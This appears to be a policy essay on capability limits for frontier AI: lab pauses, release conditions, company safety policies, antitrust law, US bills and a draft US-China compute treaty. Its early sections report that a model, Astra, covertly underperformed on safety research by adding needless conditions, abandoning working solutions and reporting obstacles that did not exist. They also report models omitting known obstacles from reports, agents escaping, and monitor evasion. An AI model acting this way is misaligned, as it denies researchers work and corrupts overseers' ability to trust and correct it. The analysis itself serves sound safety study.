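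Much of the hope for a short hold depends on AI doing a large share of the safety work. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI first noticed that Astra was doing such work badly without disclosing it. Astra added unnecessary conditions, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. A project studying sabotage by models was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model.

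OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. The testers changed only the names, comments and documentation in the code, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. They scored the work against a hidden list of items. Astra completed about 10% of them in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, according to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

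The testers looked for the cause by leaving out more and more of the attempts. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* gives the results.

| Attempts left out | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Refusals and open decisions to hold back therefore explain little of the gap. Ethical doubt was clearly associated with weaker work, though it is unclear from the figures whether one caused the other. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, and the gap grew by half when testers told Astra to be careful. Some tasks, such as training a model to avoid monitors, might look dangerous to a cautious model. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research or hiding its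 abilities, but it cannot rule out motives that never appear in the written reasoning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that an aligned model would have told the user it did not want to help.

The lost work matters to anyone planning a hold, whatever the motive for withholding help. If all safety research lost output at the rate in OpenAI's test, an eight-month hold would yield only five months' worth of research. The loss in everyday use may be far smaller. Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of employees' safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. But these figures count only the cases where Astra wrote the decision down, and most of the gap in the controlled test came from cases where it didn't.

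The result is also direct evidence that trust in one model does not necessarily carry over to the next. A company that had planned its safety research around Sol's record would have been wrong about Astra. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI could not determine why. In some tests, one of the automatic graders used in training scored silent withholding higher than either an open refusal or full help. Subtracting the effect of one training dataset from the finished model also removed the gap, but further experiments did not show that the dataset alone explained the behaviour.

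OpenAI could measure the gap because its tasks had a hidden list of correct results, which much safety research lacks. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that before people hand safety work over to AI, the systems must be free of scheming, and competent and aligned on messy, hard-to-check work. Yet Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that current models often oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on harder and larger tasks. A company can guard against some of this by keeping older models available during a hold and giving them the same safety tasks, since switching models exposed Astra's stalled project.

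The evidence is much better for barriers, access limits and shutdown drills than for defences that depend on a model's honest reasoning or willing help. The first group has a fair chance of working against the next model after repairs, while the second has changed sharply within one or two generations. A company that has to hold at the limit before those weaknesses are fixed should finish the barriers first, and its decision to lift the limit should depend on better ways of checking the model.

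### OpenAI's monitoring milestone

Pachocki of OpenAI proposes a first limit that would stay in place until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He expects the usual ways of auditing alignment to work less well as log-perplexity falls further, and models to recognise tests and training more often. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI agree that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

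One possible successor is activation monitoring, which OpenAI is investigating. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs. Researchers would look in them for signs of deception or sabotage, so the monitor would not depend on what the model writes. They would still need to show that the monitor finds the right signs and continues to find them in models trained later.

A milestone of this kind gives companies a reason to keep their models readable, because under Pachocki's proposal, a company whose models became harder to monitor would have to wait longer at the limit. Without that incentive, companies might choose a design that hides more of a model's reasoning in exchange for a little more capability. This risk came up in September 2026 after a leak about changes to OpenAI's architecture. Pachocki hurried to correct misunderstandings that Mowshowitz thought could start a race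 to the bottom on monitorability.

OpenAI gives monitoring a smaller role in its own safety argument for Astra. According to Transformer, the company calls the model's underlying alignment the main lever for avoiding harm and chain-of-thought monitoring an additional layer. The two positions are consistent only if OpenAI has some way to check that alignment, but it acknowledged that if Astra covertly held back its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

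The proposal leaves open the most important number, the share of sabotage attempts a new monitor must catch to count as a successor. A company could use the term for a monitor that catches 60% of them or one that catches 99%. Altman and Brockman concede that applying any standard will take some judgement. Developers can still reduce disputes by settling the tests before they know the results.

### A worked set of release conditions

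To get the limit raised, developers need to show that their defences work against a stronger model, but the limit forbids them to build one. They can start by testing a monitor built for the previous generation of models on the current model, which is at the limit. If the monitor passes, the developer may train a single trial model slightly above the limit, in an isolated data centre and with no role in AI research. The limit rises for everyone only after the defences have also worked against the trial model.

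The thresholds below are invented to show how specific such a standard could be. The last column gives the closest evidence from OpenAI in 2026.

| Condition | Evidence required | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring works without readable reasoning | Monitors catch more than 95% of staged sabotage attempts without seeing the chain of thought | Still investigating alternatives |
| Monitoring carries over | The catch rate falls by no more than 5 points against the next generation | Control over written reasoning rose from 1.7% to 60.9% in two generations |
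| Tests reflect real use | Serious misbehaviour is at most twice as common in real work as in tests | Astra recognised about half of its tests |
| AI does safety work honestly | A gap of less than 1 point on matched tasks | 6 points |
| Staff can stop a model | A run stops within 10 minutes of the alert in 19 of 20 surprise drills | About two and a half hours in a real incident |
| Weights are secure | Outside attackers with an employee's access fail to take them in 60 days | Many jobs still waiting for stronger security in August |

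The developer would have to meet every condition, because a good score on drills cannot make up for a monitor that misses sabotage. Testers also need enough trials to estimate the catch rate reliably. With 500 staged attempts, monitors would have to catch about 484 before testers could be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%. Monitors also need a limit on false alarms, since they could catch every attempt by flagging every decision. Even at one false alarm per 10,000 decisions, a billion decisions would produce 100,000 false alarms, and reviewing them at five minutes each would keep nearly five people busy for a year.

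No single group is well placed to judge all this. Company staff know the systems best but have an interest in passing the tests. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees risk management from inside the organisation. Even Christiano, who joined the committee in September, writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could write and run the tests. They could also inspect how the company trains its models, which Amodei already wants such evaluators to do. A public regulator would then make the decision and publish the reasons. An internal committee should be able to block a step that the regulator has approved, but not to overrule the regulator's refusal.

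Developers may never meet the conditions for lifting the limit. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says the company has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. In principle, Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

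While the limit is in place, developers should change their research if they repeatedly fail to meet the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic has described a procedure for a single model in which developers look for the cause of any misalignment, rewind training as far as necessary and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment does not seem tractable. A capability limit could work similarly. Every six months, the regulator would publish which condition had failed and why. After two failures with the same cause, developers would have to try another approach, such as a model design that is easier to monitor. The limit should never lift automatically on a review date, because companies could then just wait. The regulator might still allow a controlled increase in capability if the agreement were about to collapse, since an uncontrolled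 race with the same defences would be worse.

### How pressure could weaken the test

The easiest way to weaken a release test is to treat an unclear result as a pass. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Under a capability limit, the developer would have to show that a model is controllable, so an unclear result would keep the limit in place. Someone has to write that rule down in advance, because the company loses customers with each week of delay and gains a new reason to accept the uncertainty.

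Rules can also contain exceptions. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company had such a clause, one company releasing such a system would allow all the others to relax their requirements.

Training can make a test unreliable even if no one lowers the threshold. Christiano warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A company that trained its model until the monitors stopped raising alarms might therefore get a model that misbehaves in ways the monitors miss. Evaluators should keep some of their tests and monitors out of training, and replace any that have leaked into it.

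Companies do sometimes withhold a model that falls short of their own standards. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less reliable at staying within its permitted task and at explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, although the two scored similarly on most alignment tests. GPT-6.2 may have improved enough on GPT-6.1 to justify release, or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept the fault. If OpenAI had published a threshold before the tests, outsiders could have told which explanation was right.

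## Keeping companies to a limit under commercial pressure

A company that holds back a model loses customers, investors and staff, some of them to its rivals. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) concludes that no AI company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer.

### Two companies and a limit

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to hold at a capability limit or race past it. A company that races gains 3 points from sales and investment, but the risk of catastrophe it adds lowers both companies' results by 2 points each. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

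| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **A races** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A and B each do better if both hold than if both race. But whatever B does, A ends up one point better off by racing, because it keeps the whole gain of 3 and bears only 2 points of the danger it causes. B is in the same position, so both race and end up at −1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

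The dilemma depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is. Suppose there are n companies, each gains g by racing, and each racer costs every company r. A general hold is better for everyone than a general race if n × r is more than g, but no company will hold alone unless r is more than g. Companies are therefore stuck when

g / n < r < g

With two companies and a gain of 3, both want a slowdown but neither will start one if the danger is between 1.5 and 3 points. With six companies the range is 0.5 to 3, so this standoff is more likely when there are more rivals. People who think the danger is below the range see no problem to solve. A company that thought the danger was above it would stop by itself, as Amodei says Anthropic would if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

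Automated research could put a company that keeps to a limit alone even further behind. If OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors gain about a month on it. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI could do all of a competitor's research, that competitor might do several months' worth of work in the same month and keep getting faster.

### What changes when companies can see one another

In the table the companies choose once and never learn what the other did. In reality they choose again every month, and a company that catches its rival racing can start racing too. Say a breach goes unnoticed for d months, after which both companies race until the limit was due to end, T months after the breach began. The company that broke the limit gains 1 point a month at first and then loses 1 point a month, so its total is

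d − (T − d) = 2d − T

A company gains from breaking the limit only if it can hide the breach for more than half of the remaining time. With a year left, a breach that stays hidden for two months gives a total of −8, so keeping to the limit would have been better. A breach that stays hidden for seven months gives a total of +2.

A fixed end date is therefore a weakness. If detection takes two months, a company gains by breaking the limit once less than four months remain, and a company that expects its rival to do so has a reason to break it earlier. If the limit instead ends when developers meet a safety condition, companies do not know in advance which month will be the last. The calculation also assumes that the rival can catch up once it detects the breach, which becomes doubtful if two months of hidden automated research produce a lasting lead.

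So far, a company that races alone has kept its full gain. Amodei thinks market forces can reduce that gain, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few such messages. If customers and recruits punished a company for racing alone, its gain might drop from 3 points to 1.5. Racing alone would then leave it at −0.5, so it would prefer to hold if its rival held. It would still race if its rival raced, since −1 is better than −2. Each company would therefore hold if it were confident enough that the other would.

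Amodei's mechanism seems to work for practices that require much less sacrifice than giving up a lead. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI made its own agreements with evaluators in November. There is less evidence that recruits can make a company give up months of progress. Thezvi points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, whatever attracted them.

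Companies could also promise to keep to a limit if all the others do. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated brake of this kind, and its co-founder Jack Clark pointed out that bitter rivals had limited nuclear weapons, as Quartz (2026) reported. *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals will always refuse. That is too harsh if the company also works to persuade its rivals to join, but with six companies a single refusal does free the other five from their promise.

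### What the safety policies now promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and that promise lasted until version 2.2. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes the original text, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling got ahead of its safety procedures.

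Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In the current version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic argues more fully that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)). Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

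In the payoff table, a company that keeps to the limit alone suffers but still reduces the danger for everybody. Anthropic goes further and thinks that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. This is plausible for a company whose models add little to the overall danger, but less so for a leading company, whose methods and products rivals try to match.

Version 3.4 still contains two promises to delay, both dependent on competitors. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

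- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

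Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and none can show that its models are safe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, and has said explicitly since April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). But rivals cannot rely on it to do so when they decide whether to hold back. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard the change as a broken commitment and now expect less from every company's promises. This distrust makes conditional promises harder to use, because they depend on each company trusting the others to keep their word.

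OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves more to management. The company's leaders can approve or reject internal recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The 2025 clause lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if a rival is less careful. To use it, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

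The clause's conditions make it stricter than 80,000 Hours' summary of it as permission to cut corners if someone else does. If every company had the same clause and obeyed it, none could let its safeguards fall below those of the first company to cut corners, so safeguards would not keep weakening indefinitely. They could still weaken a lot, because a company that stays slightly above a very careless rival meets the last condition. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

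On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Days earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

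Google DeepMind made its policy conditional before Anthropic did. When it revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, it said that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

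### The pauses of 2026

Despite these weak promises, Anthropic and OpenAI both held something back in 2026. OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the critical level for hacking ability. The company announced the slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue their jobs until those jobs met the requirements, however long that took.

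On 20 September OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an automated summary of a report in The Verge. Altman and Brockman of OpenAI later wrote that the company had done this "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure.

Anthropic's best-documented sacrifice predates the steps Amodei announced on 30 November. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic had also told investors about one of the November steps, the training delay, in a stock-market filing of 26 October.

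| Company and step | Dates | What it held back | Cost the company stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | February to June | Release of one model | "A significant chunk" of its lead |
| OpenAI, August pause | Two weeks, longer for some larger runs | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and jobs below the new security standard | Significant costs and delays to research |
| OpenAI, September pause | From 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | "Real competitive cost" |
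| Anthropic, pretraining delay | At least six weeks, from November to January | The next model's pretraining run | Safety measures could slow its progress and reduce revenue |
| Anthropic, waiting-period trial | 14 days after each frontier model | Use of the model for capability research; safety work is exempt | No figure |
| Anthropic, release hold | Announced 30 November | General release of some newer models until misuse filters improve | No figure |

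Amodei said the release was on hold because safety and security must keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A release hold protects the public from misuse but does not slow research inside the company.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work without a law requiring it. They are weaker evidence that companies will hold back for the common good, because most of the work the companies did during the pauses also protected themselves. Anthropic's delay helps guard its weights, its most valuable property, against theft, and OpenAI needed to stop its agents from breaking out again.

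The commercial cost may also be smaller than it looks. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company in that position can use some of the chips freed by a training pause to serve paying customers. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

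Some safeguards cost money every day. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, so a company with a fixed number of chips would get about 17% less of that work done. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had not run this monitoring on the model that escaped, because it underestimated what the model could do. A rival that skips the monitoring, because it makes the same mistake or decides to take the risk, would avoid that 17% loss.

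Companies can also fail to follow their own rules. Under OpenAI's August rules, teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. In the breakout of 20 September, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, about two hours longer than the rule allows. It missed the deadline even though regulators and journalists were watching that month, which gave it strong reason to comply.

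Nobody outside Anthropic can check that it delayed its training run. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when training starts. Anthropic probably did move the run, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. But a competitor deciding whether to wait as well would want better evidence.

### Faster progress and new releases

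While the companies paused some of their work, Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. On 5 November, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, based partly on Anthropic's internal capability index. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted by thezvi. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from a faster increase in training compute. It also found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, though it was not sure of that.

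Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this situation, which the company counts as met if AI could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress that probably comes from automated research. Acceleration qualifies if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained without much help from AI. If algorithms and compute together multiplied a model's effective scale by 9 in a year at that earlier rate, doubling the rate would multiply it by about 81, because two years' progress would happen in one.

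From her reading of the report, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, the company said in an amended stock-market filing that it had crossed it, but based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

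Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. At that level, it plans to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems check for problems, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and have outsiders review its risk reports. The stricter measures, including a strong argument that even powerful states could not misuse or steal the models, are recommendations to the whole industry. Under the conditional promises, Anthropic would have to delay if it had a clear lead, but OpenAI released a new flagship model the same month.

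The calls to slow down did not visibly slow releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's report and ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, although it had cancelled GPT-6.1 in September.

Amodei never promised to stop releasing models, and companies had presumably begun work on these before he called for a slowdown. Release dates are therefore a poor measure of how fast research is moving now. METR's data are better, but they end in October 2026, before Anthropic's pretraining delay and waiting-period trial. They show how strong the pull towards faster progress had become, but not whether those steps will counter it.

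### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could help reveal a breach of the limit sooner. Anthropic has given six METR staff employee-like access. The company cannot veto their reports but may require narrow redactions. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a defined area. It may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Amodei compares such evaluators to the officials that regulators place inside large banks. Any company can start at once because it doesn't need an agreement with its competitors.

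For a report on Anthropic's progress, METR's investigators saw internal benchmark scores, compute figures and records of agents' spending, and interviewed about 15 key employees. They then wrote about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in the report, and before publication it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Thezvi thinks both companies have given evaluators less than the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

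Company secrecy is less of an obstacle to enforcing a limit than to understanding progress. To check that Anthropic is keeping to a limit, a competitor only needs reliable answers to questions such as whether a pretraining run began before 1 January, or whether researchers used a new model for capability work within its first 14 days. Evaluators could publish those answers without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. They would need the right to see all large computing jobs, and the company would have to give up any power to redact a finding that it had broken the rule.

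Evaluators also have to be inside every company that could break the limit. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI could each prove they were keeping to it, Meta, xAI and Google could still exceed it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described the same problem in August, when OpenAI slowed down while Meta was speeding up.

### Shared standards and the White House accord

Evaluators need an agreed rule to check. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They describe publishing its perplexity results, despite their commercial sensitivity, as a step towards a shared measure. According to Siddiqui, Altman had told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach. Anthropic plans to publish a policy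 framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The broadest commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Brockman, xAI's Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

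The one-page accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor also checks it, and a board committee receives both sets of findings. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor or testing method.

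The accord does very little to limit capabilities, because its four layers apply at any level of capability and any speed. It is valuable because it brings Meta, xAI and Google into the same arrangement as Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, which could later become law. If they settled on one auditor and one set of tests, each company could compare the others' conduct with its own.

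### Antitrust law

The most useful agreement, a promise among competitors to slow down together, is also the riskiest to sign under US law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own makes no agreement, but a court could treat a joint slowdown as an output restriction, which is an agreement to limit the quantity, quality or pace of what companies produce, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

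If the only purpose of such an agreement is to restrict production, it is illegal per se. The court does not weigh its effects, and a good motive is unlikely to make it legal. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts apply the rule of reason and weigh its benefits for competition against its harm.

A safety argument does not reliably protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making a very similar argument if they defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI unsafe.

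Holland & Knight thinks the antitrust risk of an agreement depends heavily on its form, and that companies face less risk if they invest jointly in safety research but each set their own timetable. That gives up most of the benefit, because the lack of a common timetable keeps each company from slowing down. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which eases the rules for joint research, offers only partial protection. Limits on training compute, on the structure of training runs and on the use of AI in AI research each raise their own antitrust questions.

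Amodei wants the government to mediate between the companies or waive the antitrust rules for agreements on pacing. A narrow waiver would be best. It could cover a published capability limit, the tests that define it and the exchange of compliance reports, but not prices, customers or wages. An expiry date would oblige Congress to review whether the companies had used the waiver for safety or to protect their profits.

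### Bills in Congress

A law that applied to every company would need no agreement between competitors, and its penalties would change the payoffs. In the example, a company gains one point by racing, so an expected penalty of more than one point makes holding the better choice, whatever its rival does. If the regulator catches only one breach in four, the penalty has to be more than four points. Evaluators who help the regulator catch more breaches therefore allow the law to set smaller penalties.

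The US government sometimes restrains AI companies even without a general law. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These cases show that the government can stop a release when it wants to. But officials acted with few published rules, which makes it hard for companies to plan, and the restrictions did not cover internal research.

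By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main feature | Weakness as a capability limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A federal regulator with evaluations | No binding federal safety standards |
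| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before release of an advanced model | Approval comes after training, and possibly after internal use |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties, power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing, and it has one Republican backer. If Congress passed it at the start of 2027, most of it would take effect in mid-2028. METR's estimate implies that by then Anthropic would have made as much progress as it used to make in about three years, even if it did not accelerate further. Congress could shorten the delay by starting evaluators' access and the reporting of large training runs immediately, since both already exist in voluntary form.

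People disagree about whether federal law should replace state law. California's SB 53 already regulates frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. Amodei fought a 2025 attempt to block state laws without any federal replacement, and he wants a federal bill to mainly set minimum requirements that states can add to. He also thinks that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. Thezvi agrees on both points, and doubts that mandatory tests and audits will achieve much unless somebody has the power to act on a bad result.

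### The charge of regulatory capture

Some opponents think the companies want these rules as a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, for example by making it too expensive for new competitors to enter. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". He made the same charge against Amodei's plan in November 2026, according to Axios.

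The journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei are sincere. He sees a real disagreement between people who expect gradual improvement and people who expect AI to learn to improve itself. Amodei's record supports the claim of sincerity, since he was working on AI risks in 2016, long before Anthropic had a market position to protect. But a rule can protect large companies even if they honestly believe it is necessary.

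A rule is better judged by its details than by the motives behind it. Audits, reports and evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a big one. Some legislators have tried to address this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. Large customers may expect the same paperwork from an exempt start-up, or the start-up may grow past the revenue threshold.

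By contrast, a capability cap binds the companies at the frontier first, while those behind may keep improving until they reach the same level. A cap that stopped the best models for a year would give weaker competitors a year to catch up, which a market leader would not normally want. Amodei has also opposed weaker liability and a federal ban on state rules, both of which a company seeking protection would normally support.

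The suspicion is more reasonable if the leading companies would write the tests or choose the auditors. A large company could then pick a measure that makes its models look safe, or a safety standard that only its technology meets. Legislators can guard against this by leaving those choices to a regulator with its own technical staff, publishing the standards for comment, and paying for small developers' audits with a fee on the largest training budgets.

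## Agreeing and verifying a limit between rival states

Congress can impose a limit on OpenAI and Anthropic, but not on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If the United States and China paused together and other countries did not, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A longer limit needs an agreement that starts with the United States and China and extends to other countries, and the two need a way to verify that the other is complying.

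### A draft treaty with numbers in it

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft treaty with commentary. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence with today's methods. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is ready to sign the treaty and describe its numbers as best guesses. It is still the best worked example because it specifies procedures that shorter proposals leave out.

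| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It would have blocked the training of DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ operations), DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training computation it takes to make a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will gradually make the limit less effective.

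The treaty would not withdraw those older models, and nobody could recall the many whose weights developers have already published. People could keep using existing versions of ChatGPT, and companies could keep building systems for particular jobs, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. The treaty's technical body could allow runs above 10²⁴ for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars. The separate limit of 10²³ would stop developers from heavily improving a strong old model with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3.

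Limits on compute alone would not stop progress in algorithms, so the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training over scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research to monitor and which to forbid. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a compute limit last.

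An Executive Council of the United States and China would govern the treaty by consensus and could admit other members later. The technical body would run the inspections. In an emergency its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors cannot check a training limit unless they know where the chips are. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s at a site it has declared to the technical body. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres would stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely.

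The following times assume, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips do 8-bit calculations at half their maximum speed.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
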